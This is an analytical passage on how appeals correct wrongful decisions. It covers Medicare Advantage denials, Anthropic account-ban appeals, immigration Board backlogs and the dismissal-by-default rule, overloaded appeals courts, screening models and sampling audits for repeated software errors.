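Appeals against health insurers usually succeed when people bring them. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that now cover more than half of the people on Medicare. Almost all of them require prior authorization for some services, meaning that the insurer must approve the treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organization, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year.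 Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all denials that appeals reversed:

share reversed = appeal rate × overturn rate = 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9%

That is about 380,000 reversals. Insurers upheld roughly 90,000 denials, and nobody contested the other 3.6 million.

Perhaps the people who didn't appeal mostly had weak cases. The trend gives some reason to doubt it. Between 2019 and 2024 the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and the overturn rate stayed above 80% in every year. If the people who had previously held back had weak cases, the extra appeals should have failed more often. (The mix of denials may also have changed over those years, so this is only a hint.)

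Appeals can have a high overturn rate and still correct very few decisions. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 1% of the equipment denials and 5% of the ambulance denials, although the equipment appeals were more than twice as likely to succeed.

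*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed, so about 17% of all the denials were reversed. A contractor called naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied them more often than others did. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed.

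KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these numbers with the inspector general's figures for two costlier kinds of care. Patients and providers appealed 31% of denials for inpatient rehabilitation and won 43% of the appeals. For long-term care hospitals, both rates were 36%. In each case appeals reversed about 13% of all denials, not far from the 17% for nursing facilities, even though the overturn rates differ greatly.

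KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public program for people with low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Federal rules do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they receive, so the calculation cannot be completed for 2025. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so they do not show that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter on appeal after 2024.

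A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. Kerri Balbone, an executive at an Illinois medical group, said in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed* that about 60% of the appeals her group won depended on administrative problems such as missing records. Medicare Advantage insurers have another reason to reverse a denial, because if they uphold it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's official quality rating.

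KFF's and the inspector general's figures don't show how many of the denials were made or prepared by software, so for now they are better evidence about who appeals than about the mistakes automated systems make. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they decide using AI or similar technology.

### Account bans by an AI company

Account bans at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, are closer to an automated first tier. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), versions of Claude monitor conversations for violations and power the company's enforcement. The ban figures do not separate automated decisions from those a person confirmed.

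For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. Users therefore appealed 3.6% of bans and won 3.3% of those appeals, which reversed about 0.12% of all bans. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, or about 0.37% of all bans. These percentages are approximate because some appeals will concern bans from an earlier period.

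| Adverse decisions | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of all reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic bans, July–December 2025 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The simplest explanation for the low share is that most of the bans were right. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy and sign-ups from unsupported countries among the reasons for a ban, and people banned on those grounds will often know that they have no case. Some accounts may also be disposable, and their owners would rather open another than appeal. But a wrongly banned person with a free account also has little to gain from an appeal and may switch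 to a competitor, so the absence of an appeal doesn't show that a ban was right.

The change in 2026 is harder to explain. Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. At the previous overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Its systems may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or the new bans may have affected people better able to defend themselves. The appeal rate barely moved, so an overseer who tracked only that rate would have missed the change.

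### What keeps people from appealing

Many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Denial notices should tell them how, but HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply*, an audit of a Medicaid plan, found some that lacked required contact information or were not in the patient's language. The auditors estimated that 21% of the plan's denials in 2023 broke at least one federal or state requirement, a figure that also counts other failings such as late notices.

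When a notice gives no reasons, the person also has to guess what evidence to send. A banned user who doesn't know which message led to the ban can do little more than insist that she followed the rules.

Whether a wrongful denial is corrected often depends on whether the patient gets help. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, whose insurer paid for tests to see if she could have a liver transplant, then repeatedly refused to cover the operation. Her husband remembers thinking that there was nothing left to do. She won approval with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the new liver in May 2026. More often, the help comes from a doctor's office. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that one physician-owned clinic in Iowa has about 30 employees working on prior authorizations. A patient at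 a small practice may have no such help, so two patients with the same wrongful denial can have very different chances of a correction.

Appealing is also expensive. According to ILRC (2026), an immigration law nonprofit, an appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals cost $1,030 in early 2026, and a lawyer's fees would be extra. The government also issued a rule that would have cut the filing deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10 and let the Board dismiss most of them without full review. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Toss Immigrant Appeals Blocked by Federal Judge* (2026) reported that a federal judge struck down the main parts of the rule the day before it was due to take effect. A ten-day limit would have been hardest on the people in Hausman's study who needed months to find a lawyer.

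Paperwork can stop people even earlier. When Hausman wrote, an immigrant asking to stay because deportation would cause a family member exceptional hardship had to fill in an eight-page form in English or supply a certified translation. She also had to pay a fee or ask the judge to waive it, give the government's lawyers copies of everything, and prove she had done so. Someone who gives up at this stage has no application for the judge to refuse, so the Board has very little to review.

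Delay makes a successful appeal less valuable. In the inspector general's cases, an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. A patient waiting in a hospital bed may owe a daily charge, and some patients will go home or accept cheaper care before a reversal could help them. Similarly, a banned user who relies on an account for work may have to replace it before anyone replies.

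### How obstacles change what the second tier sees

Obstacles always reduce the number of errors that reach the second tier, but they can push the hit rate in either direction. If W people were wrongly refused and a fraction a of them appeal, while R people were rightly refused and a fraction b of them appeal, then:

π = aW / (aW + bR)

The number of errors corrected is aWs, as long as the second tier can hear every appeal. An obstacle that discourages people with good cases and people with weak cases equally leaves π unchanged. π rises if the obstacle mainly discourages people with weak cases, and falls if it mainly discourages people with good ones.

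In the running example, the first tier refuses 30,000 people, 5,000 of them wrongly. The appeal rates below are invented, and s is 0.9 as before.

| Situation | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Hit rate (π) | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 2,500 | 3,750 | 40% | 2,250 |
| Half of them don't know they can appeal | 1,250 | 1,875 | 40% | 1,125 |
| A fee deters mostly weak cases | 2,000 | 500 | 80% | 1,800 |
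| The notice gives no reasons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% | 900 |

Ignorance of the right to appeal halves the number of corrections but leaves the hit rate unchanged, so reviewers would notice only that they had less work. The fee doubles the hit rate, but 450 fewer people get their decision corrected. The fee can still be worthwhile if the second tier is short of time. If the second tier had room for only 4,000 reviews and no way to pick out the better appeals, it would correct 1,440 errors without the fee and 1,800 with it.

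These averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose the software misreads pay stubs in Spanish and wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Because the notice is in English, only 1% of them appeal, and their ten appeals arrive among more than 6,000 others. Reviewers will probably correct most of the ten but may never realize that another 990 people have the same problem. The inspector general's nursing-care figures could hide a similar difference. Insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else, but the overall overturn rate of 95% does not show whether the residents appealed as often as other patients.

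Missing appeals can even distort the standard reviewers apply. When Hausman wrote, the Board would not overturn a judge's refusal to postpone a case unless the immigrant could show that the refusal had harmed her and affected the outcome. An immigrant who needed the extra time to find a lawyer usually can't show this, because without a lawyer she doesn't appeal. Those who do appeal have mostly found a lawyer anyway, so the refusal did them less harm. The Board therefore learns about refused postponements mainly from the people they harmed least, which is one reason Hausman wants it to also review some randomly chosen cases.

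## What happens when the second tier is overloaded?

Suppose that 6,000 people a year appeal to a second tier that can properly examine 4,000 cases. The pile of unheard cases grows by 2,000 a year, so after three years it holds 6,000 cases, or 18 months of work. In general, if A appeals arrive each year and A is larger than K, then after t years:

backlog = (A − K)t

wait in years = (A − K)t / K

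The wait grows as long as A exceeds K, and it outlasts the surge that caused it. If appeals fall back to 4,000 in the fourth year, the second tier can keep up again, but everyone still waits 18 months. To clear the backlog in two years, the second tier would have to hear 7,000 cases a year instead of 4,000.

Automated first tiers make a sudden gap between appeals and review capacity more likely, because they can scale up their decisions much faster than anyone can hire reviewers. For example, appeals against Anthropic's account bans rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next.

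Delay also changes who appeals. A long queue makes an appeal worth less to an applicant who was wrongly refused benefits. But someone who can stay in the country until the second tier rules gains from the wait, whether or not she has a case. If the wait is worth D to her, an appeal without merit is worth rG + D instead of rG. A longer queue raises D and attracts more weak appeals, which lengthen the queue further.

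### Refusing some cases or rushing all of them

To stop the queue from growing, the second tier has to turn cases away or spend less time on each. Suppose that 40% of the 6,000 appeals, or 2,400, concern wrong decisions. If reviewers hear 4,000 appeals and refuse the rest without looking at them, they see 1,600 of the wrong decisions and correct 1,440. If they instead hear all 6,000 and spend two-thirds of the usual time on each, they see all 2,400 and correct more errors than by refusing appeals, as long as the correction rate, s, stays above 0.6.

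Rushing can therefore be the better choice, but it is much harder to detect. People know when the second tier has refused to hear their appeal, but they receive the same letter whether it was read hurriedly or carefully.

The overturn rate is a poor guide too. With r = 2%, reviewers who carefully hear 4,000 appeals overturn 37% of the decisions. If they rush through all 6,000 and s falls to 0.7, they overturn 29% but correct 240 more errors. If s falls to 0.5, they overturn 21% and correct 240 fewer errors than with careful review. An outsider who saw either drop in the overturn rate might conclude that the first tier had improved.

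### A flood of cases in two federal courts

Some American judges had long suspected that appeals courts reverse decisions less often when they are busy. Upholding a decision is quicker, because a reversal usually needs a carefully researched opinion. Judges short of time may also reject more arguments on the ground that a lawyer failed to raise them properly at trial. But the long decline in reversal rates was weak evidence for this suspicion, because the mix of appeals had changed along with their number.

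Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a better test. In 2002, the US Attorney General promised to clear about 56,000 cases waiting at the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Board let single members uphold most deportation orders without giving reasons, and it roughly doubled its output. Many of the people who lost went on to the federal courts of appeals. About three-quarters of them came under two of these courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in both circuits and by much less in the others.

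Huang looked at civil appeals on matters such as contracts, copyright and civil rights. These were unrelated to immigration and came from trial courts that the surge had not affected. If the two overloaded courts began to decide these appeals differently and the other circuits did not, the extra workload was the likely reason.

Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the extra cases had lowered each rate by about 4 percentage points, which is nearly two-fifths of the reversals in the Second Circuit and almost a third of those in the Ninth. Rates in the other circuits stayed roughly flat. The drop remained when Huang left out people without lawyers, and when he also left out cases involving the federal government,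 whose lawyers were busy with the immigration cases.

The Second Circuit provided a further check when, by early 1998, five of its 13 judgeships were vacant and its chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell sharply, then recovered once the Senate filled four of the seats. A change in the court's politics can't easily explain the fall and recovery, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

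A court can become more deferential without changing its official standards of review. Huang warns of "silent splits", in which two courts describe a test in the same words but one applies it more strictly. By 2005, though, the Second Circuit had openly begun to defer more on some questions that mix law and fact. The number of civil appeals did not change abruptly, so litigants do not seem to have noticed the fall in reversals.

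It is less clear how much harm this did. Out of 1,000 civil appeals, the Second Circuit would have reversed about 100 before the surge and 62 during it. If all 38 missing reversals would have corrected errors, the loss was serious. But an appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think, and a court that loses that time may be wise to defer more. If half of the missing reversals would have been mistakes, the court left 19 errors in place but also avoided overturning 19 correct decisions. Deference lowers r as well as s, and Huang's data cannot separate the two effects.

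### How firm is the finding?

Shay Lavie studied the same surge and reached a different conclusion about the Ninth Circuit. According to a summary by the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, he agreed that the Second Circuit reversed fewer civil cases under pressure, and blamed its reluctance to change its procedures. He thought the Ninth Circuit coped by being more flexible. Its judges dissented slightly less often and published slightly more opinions, and he found no comparable drop in reversals. The two findings differ because they are based on different statistical methods for estimating what the reversal rates would have been without the surge.

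The blog questions both studies. It points out that the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate rose from under 3% to over 11% during 2005, a much larger change than the effect in dispute. (Huang's broader definition of a reversal may explain why his rates for the preceding years are higher.) It adds that heavier caseloads have clearly slowed appeals in the Sixth Circuit, but reports seeing no evidence that judges put less effort into them.

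Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes*, repeated Huang's analysis and got the same estimates with Huang's data, but not with data from CourtListener, a large public database of court opinions. Howell blames the quality of the database, and Huang's official court records do seem the better source for counting outcomes. Still, nobody has yet confirmed the result with independent data.

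Howell also tested the reverse, whether courts overturn more decisions when they gain judges, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each extra judgeship was associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the reversal rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 1.3. Only four of the courts ever added four or more judges at once, so the data are weak evidence either way.

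The evidence that overload reduces reversals is therefore fairly good for the Second Circuit, where it happened twice and Huang and Lavie agree, but weaker elsewhere. All of it concerns human reviewers. Software does not get tired or hurried, but an operator who cuts the computing time for each case to save money could also lower s without anyone noticing.

### Screening appeals before hearing them

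An overloaded court can also quickly look at each appeal and hear only the promising ones. Lawyers call this discretionary review, and the US Supreme Court uses it. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) worked out when this quick look is worthwhile.

In his example, a full appeal costs everyone involved $100,000 in total, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The look brings either good news (the appeal has a 90% chance of success) or bad news (a 10% chance). A full appeal is worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000 after good news, but isn't worth holding after bad news.

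Let q be the chance of success as the appellant sees it at the start. For the numbers to be consistent, the chance of good news must be (q − 0.1)/0.8. The two routes are then worth:

direct appeal = $250,000q − $100,000

preliminary look = $125,000 × (q − 0.1)/0.8 − $20,000

| Initial chance of success (q) | Value of direct appeal | Value of preliminary look | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | Drop the case |
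| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 | Preliminary look |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | Preliminary look |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | Direct appeal |

The preliminary look becomes worthwhile at q = 23%, and a direct appeal is better from 69%. Above 69%, the court would nearly always hear the case anyway, so the look mostly wastes $20,000.

Only the appellant knows q before the court examines the case, so Shavell proposes letting appellants choose between the two routes. Many who were unsure of their case would choose the cheaper one. He found no legal system that offers both.

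But appellants' interests differ from society's. If an appellant pays only $40,000 of the full $100,000 cost of an appeal and values a reversal at the same $250,000, she will appeal whenever her chance of success exceeds 16%, even though a direct appeal is worth its full cost only above 40%. This is one reason compulsory screening could work better than offering a choice. But a court that cares too much about its own time may turn down too many appeals.

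Shavell's model has no fixed limit on capacity, but one is easy to add. When every reviewer is busy, hearing one appeal means not hearing another, and the cost of the first includes the lost benefit of the second. If this loss adds $50,000 to the cost of a full appeal, the two thresholds rise to 31% and 77%. An overloaded second tier should therefore drop more cases and screen more of the strong ones.

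Screening helps only if the quick look is informative. Suppose the look can only move a case's estimated chance of success from 50% to either 40% or 60%. A full appeal just breaks even at 40% and is worth $50,000 at 60%. Screening first is worth half of $50,000, minus the look's $20,000 cost, or $5,000. Hearing the appeal directly is worth $25,000.

### Dismissal by default at the Board of Immigration Appeals

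The Board's faster work overloaded the federal courts after 2002, and now the Board itself is badly overloaded. It had 202,946 appeals pending in September 2025. Over the next 12 months it received 169,538 more, according to The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026). It completed nearly 46,400 in that time, according to *EOIR Announces Fiscal Year 2026 Significant Accomplishments* (2026) from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the part of the Justice Department that runs the immigration courts. The backlog formula gives about 326,000 pending appeals at the end of the year, and the actual figure was 325,774. At the current pace, the Board would need seven years to clear them even if nobody filed another appeal.

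The department responded with a rule that makes dismissal the normal outcome. Under the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim version issued in February, a single member dismisses each appeal unless he or she refers it to the full Board and a majority votes within 10 days of filing to hear it. A written dismissal follows within 15 days of filing, and the immigration judge's decision becomes final. The immigrant can then ask a federal court to review it.

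The rule also shortens the deadline for most appeals to 10 days, though many asylum cases keep 30 because a statute requires it. Any argument the appellant leaves out of the first notice is lost.

The department argues that the Board could not catch up even with more money and better management, and says that enlarging it did not help. In the last quarter of 2024, 28 members completed 8,405 cases. In the summer of 2025, after the department had decided to shrink the Board to 15 permanent posts, 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones completed 11,473. Output per member more than doubled, from 300 cases a quarter to at least 600, or about ten per working day. The department blames the Board's earlier leaders for part of the backlog, but the completion figures do not show why output rose. Given Huang's study, one possibility is that members looked less closely at each case.

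Extra members could still help. At the faster pace, 60 to 70 members could decide as many appeals as now arrive, though they would not reduce the backlog. The overload results partly from enlarging the first tier while shrinking the second. The department hired more than 300 permanent immigration judges in the 2026 fiscal year alone, and the immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases that year, about 21 times as many as the Board.

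The department's other main argument is that the Board rarely disagrees with immigration judges. Between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, it sustained 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or 0.2%. Full review would be a waste of time if only 0.2% of the appealed decisions were wrong, but the true share may be higher. The figure leaves out cases that the Board sent back to the judge, some of which may have ended well for the immigrant, and it depends on how closely the Board looked. When an overloaded second tier upholds nearly everything, its low reversal rate then seems to justify even less review. Hausman also found that many immigrants with good cases in the same courts never reach the Board.

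Under the new system, the Board intends to pick appeals that raise new or complex legal questions, whereas in Shavell's version of screening the court picks the appeals most likely to succeed. If an immigration judge overlooks a document in a routine case, the error raises no new legal question, so the Board could properly dismiss the appeal however obvious the mistake.

The first look would also be very quick. If 15 members shared last year's appeals equally, each would screen about 45 every working day, or one every 11 minutes, before starting on the backlog. The department says the Board will consider the entire record before dismissing a case. But the interim rule also requires the single member to dismiss "without further consideration" unless he or she refers the case to the full Board.

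### Objections to the rule and the court ruling

Critics object most strongly to the effect on people without lawyers. Only a third of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024. The department replies that someone who loses before a judge would have up to 55 days to find one, counting the 10 days to file, the 15 days before dismissal and the 30 days to petition a federal court. But a lawyer hired on day 20 cannot add an argument that was left out of the notice filed on day 10. The department accepts that some people will find it harder to get help but considers faster decisions more important.

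The opponents included fourteen former members of the Board, whose comment is recorded in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*.

Five nonprofit organizations sued, and on March 8, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the rule's main parts, including dismissal by default and the ten-day deadline (*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, 2026). The court found that the department had cut back a significant right of review without first seeking the public comment that the law requires. It did not decide whether immigration law or the Constitution allows dismissal by default. It left some smaller changes in force, such as a requirement that both sides file their briefs at the same time.

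The department said in May that it would appeal, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds To Challenge Nix Of Fast-Track Immigration Appeals Rule*. It also completed the comment process, receiving 1,615 comments, and published a final rule on November 17. The official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), describes the changes from the February version as minor. The department maintains that it has now fixed the defect the court found. Dismissal by default and the ten-day deadline are due to apply to decisions that immigration judges issue from December 17, 2026. A new lawsuit could still raise the objections that the court left undecided.

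### Passing the load to the next tier

A dispute can continue after an appeal is dismissed. Advocates quoted in JURIST's *Justice Department's rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns* warned that the rule could shift pressure from the Board to the federal courts, as happened in 2002.

The department expects no significant increase in court cases. It reasons that immigrants who would have lost at the Board will go to court as often as before, and that courts could never review the cases immigrants won at the Board. The second point is weak, because a person whom the Board would have saved from deportation will now receive a dismissal, which gives her a reason to go to court.

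The pace of decisions matters more. The department concedes that more people may petition the courts each year if the Board issues decisions faster. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five Board decisions leads to a petition. If the Board disposed of 169,538 appeals a year instead of 46,400, the federal courts would receive about 25,000 more cases. They now finish roughly 50,000 appeals of all kinds a year, so their caseload would grow by half, about as much as the Second and Ninth Circuits' did in Huang's study. A saving at one tier could therefore lead to fewer reversals in unrelated cases at the next.

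The department makes an exception for appeals about bond for detained immigrants. The Board will continue to hear these in full, because the immigrants cannot take bond decisions to a federal appeals court in the usual way. But when an immigration judge wrongly rules against the government, the government cannot petition the federal courts, so if the Board dismisses its appeal by default, only the Attorney General could correct the error.

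### Making appeals harder to bring

The second tier can also reduce its load by making people do more before anyone reads their appeal. Atreja, Im and colleagues tested this in *AppealMod* (2024), in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. They randomly assigned users who appealed a ban to either the usual process or one that first asked for more information. Many users in the second group gave up. Over four months, the volunteer moderators had to look at only 30% of that group's appeals and fewer than 10% of the abusive ones, yet they granted about as many appeals as in the other group.

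This large saving suggests that most of those who gave up had weak cases, but some may have had good ones. The extra information may have made moderators more willing to grant the remaining appeals, which would hide the loss of deserving ones. Moderators may also lift a correct ban because the user apologizes, so the number of granted appeals is not the same as the number of corrected errors.

The extra step helps only if it is easier for people with a good case than for people with a weak one. Asking a banned user to explain what happened probably meets this test, since someone who did nothing wrong has something to explain. A ten-day deadline for appealing a deportation order does not, because a person wrongly ordered deported can't find a lawyer any more easily in that time than a person rightly ordered deported.

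Fees can also fail to reduce the number of appeals. Congress raised the fee for an appeal to the Board to $900 in 2025, and the department reported early in 2026 that the number of appeals had not appreciably changed. Some people can have the fee waived. For many others, the chance to stay in the country, or even the delay, is worth far more than $900, so the fee does little to discourage weak appeals but still shuts out people who cannot pay.

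### Capping the flow of cases

An overseer could instead cap the number of cases. The simplest cap accepts the first 4,000 appeals each year and turns away the rest. This keeps the queue short, but it favors people who can file quickly because they already have a lawyer or a well-staffed doctor's office. If 6,000 people appeal and 2,400 of them have a good case, the cap shuts out 800 of those good cases even if speed is unrelated to merit. Choosing the 4,000 by lottery would shut out just as many, but it wouldn't favor the best prepared.

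The limit could also apply to refusals in the first tier. If an automated system refuses 30,000 applicants a year and 20% of them appeal, the second tier receives 6,000 cases. With a limit of 20,000 refusals, it would receive about 4,000, which it can handle. The other 10,000 applicants would wait for a caseworker or receive a provisional approval. Both options cost money, and some of the approvals would be wrong. But this version makes the operator, who chose to decide so many cases so quickly, pay for the shortage of review capacity.

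If the overseer requires only that appeals stay below 4,000, the operator can comply by writing vaguer notices or hiding the appeal form. The appeal rate will then fall from 20% to 13% without the operator reconsidering any refusals. A limit on refusals is harder to evade this way, because discouraging appeals does not reduce the number of refusals.

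## What changes when the same mistake is repeated across many cases?

Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 errors in the running example have the same cause. The software counts a one-off payment, such as a tax refund, as monthly income, and so refuses 3,000 people who qualify for the benefit. The other 2,000 errors are unrelated to each other. The first tier's error rate is still 5%, but an overseer can now correct most of the errors without reviewing most of the cases.

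The faulty rule affects 3% of the 100,000 decisions. If the overseer draws n of them at random, the chance of including at least one that the rule spoiled is

1 − 0.97^n

For n = 100, this is about 95%. Reviewers who miss one error in ten would still correct at least one of these cases 94% of the time.

A single miscounted tax refund may look like an isolated slip, so the overseer may want to find at least two. A 95% chance of doing so requires a sample of 157 cases, a small part of the 4,000 that the second tier can examine. Rare faults are much harder to find by sampling. If the rule had affected only 100 people, a sample of 100 cases would include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and the overseer would need about 3,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%.

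Once somebody recognizes the fault, the developers can correct the rule and rerun the old cases. Suppose this costs $200,000 and each review costs $1,000, as before.

| Method | Errors corrected | Total cost | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 100 cases, then repair the rule | 3,000 | $300,000 | $100 |
| Hear 3,000 separate appeals about the rule | 2,700 | $3 million | $1,111 |
| Hear 5,000 appeals to reach the 2,000 unrelated errors | 1,800 | $5 million | $2,778 |

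The last row assumes that the usual 40% of appeals are valid, so 3,000 of the 5,000 are not. Reviewers have to correct these errors one at a time, because correcting one gives them no information about the next.

The repair leaves an error rate of 2%. When the error rate is below 2.2%, random review with this second tier spoils more decisions than it corrects. An overseer who has fixed the common fault should therefore rely on appeals, or on some other way of picking out likely errors, to correct the rest.

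### Samples drawn in clusters

Auditors often save effort by choosing a few offices and checking many cases from each. If errors repeat within offices, these cases tell the auditor less than the same number drawn from everywhere. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases the auditor takes from each cluster, such as an office. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two cases from the same cluster are than two cases from different clusters. It is 0 if the cluster makes no difference, and 1 if the decisions in each cluster are either all right or all wrong.

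If an audit covers 400 cases, 50 from each of eight offices, and errors within an office have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The audit is then about as precise as one of 400/10.8, or about 37, independent cases. If it finds an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points instead of 2, so the auditor can't tell a nearly perfect system from one that gets a tenth of its decisions wrong.

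Clustering also makes a fault easier to miss altogether. If all 3,000 repeated errors came from 3% of the offices, eight randomly chosen offices would include at least one of them only 22% of the time, even though the auditor reads four times as many cases as in the first example.

Drawing cases at random from the full 100,000 avoids both problems, but the sample describes only decisions already made. If the developers add a second faulty rule next month, the error rate can double at once, and nobody could predict that from an audit of this month's cases. The error rate in an office of a hundred caseworkers rarely changes so abruptly.

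### When everyone appeals, or almost no one does

A repeated error can also send many appeals to the second tier at once. If all 3,000 people appeal together and the second tier can examine 4,000 cases a year, their appeals would take up nine months of its capacity. Everyone who files after them would wait nine months longer, including people whose cases don't involve tax refunds.

The second tier can hear a few test cases and apply the result to the others. Courts do something similar with group claims, or class actions. If 30 of 3,000 cases are enough to establish what went wrong, the second tier avoids 2,970 full reviews, though someone still has to check that each remaining case involves the faulty rule.

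A shared error is easy to recognize when identical appeals arrive in a wave, but harder when they are few and spread out. If only 5% of the 3,000 people appeal over a year, 20 reviewers will each see seven or eight of these cases among about 200 others. Each reviewer can correct all of them without realizing that they have a common cause. In much the same way, the successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon were not connected with one another. Counting the reasons for reversal would reveal the pattern, but only if reviewers record them in a form that can be counted.

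### Precedent as a way to save effort

Courts use precedent so that one decision can settle many cases. Kastellec summarizes a model by Lewis Kornhauser in which all judges want correct outcomes and have limited time. Appeals judges spend longer on each case than trial judges, so they are more likely to get the law right, and trial judges should therefore follow them. Appeals judges should also follow their own earlier rulings, because the time they would spend reconsidering an old question is better spent on a new one.

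In this model, trial judges should not follow one another. They decide quickly, and an appeals court learns more about a difficult question from several independent attempts than from one attempt that the others copied. A single automated system loses this benefit because it approaches the question the same way every time.

*Appellate Lawmaking in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Badawi and Baker, 2014) gives a numerical example of how much review a precedent can save. Seven equally likely accident cases lie on a scale of recklessness, at 0, 0.1, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 and 1. Existing precedents hold that a defendant at 0.1 is not liable and one at 0.95 is. The trial court decides every case between them by the closer precedent, so it finds the defendants at 0.35 and 0.5 not liable. The appeals court wants everyone above 0.1 to be liable.

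When the trial court lets a defendant off, the appeals court knows the case is at 0, 0.1, 0.35 or 0.5, and it thinks the decision is wrong at two of these four values. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 for the appeals court, looking into the case is worth up to 50.

Now suppose that the appeals court reviews the case at 0.7, agrees that the defendant is liable, and publishes an opinion explaining why. The case at 0.5 is closer to this precedent than to the one at 0.1, so the trial court starts to decide it as "liable" too. Only one of the three remaining "not liable" outcomes is wrong, and looking into one is worth up to 33. The share of all cases that end wrongly has fallen from two in seven to one in seven, even though the appeals court only upheld a correct decision.

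The example depends on a trial court with no preferences of its own that follows the closest precedent. Badawi and Baker also model trial courts that want particular outcomes, and find that the appeals court has to keep checking these courts no matter how much law it has made. A government agency with a savings target is more like the second kind of court.

### Courts that look for recurring faults

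In most mass adjudication, few cases reach a court. In 2013, Social Security's administrative law judges decided 629,337 disability claims, and claimants took 18,779 decisions to the federal courts. That is about 3%, too few for the courts to correct many errors one at a time.

*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* agrees with earlier critics that correcting errors and setting precedents do not by themselves justify having federal courts review so many agency decisions. But it argues that judges also provide a more useful "problem-oriented oversight", in which they notice a recurring fault in how an agency works and press the agency to fix it. The fault may be a biased immigration judge whom the agency has failed to deal with, or a guidance document that leads Social Security's judges to write bad denials.

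Courts have some advantages in this work. People with grievances bring the evidence to them, and judges don't depend on the agency for their jobs. The agency's own checks also miss many errors. Every disability case has gone through an internal appeals body before it reaches a federal court, yet Social Security's lawyers concede that they can't defend the decision in about 15% of the cases claimants bring there.

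But judges may see too few examples to notice a pattern. Suppose a bad guidance document causes 3,000 wrongful denials and 3% of them reach court. That is 90 cases, or about one for each of the 94 federal districts. The article therefore proposes that courts collect and analyze simple data from their appeals. It acknowledges that courts practice this kind of oversight unevenly and that its benefits are hard to measure.

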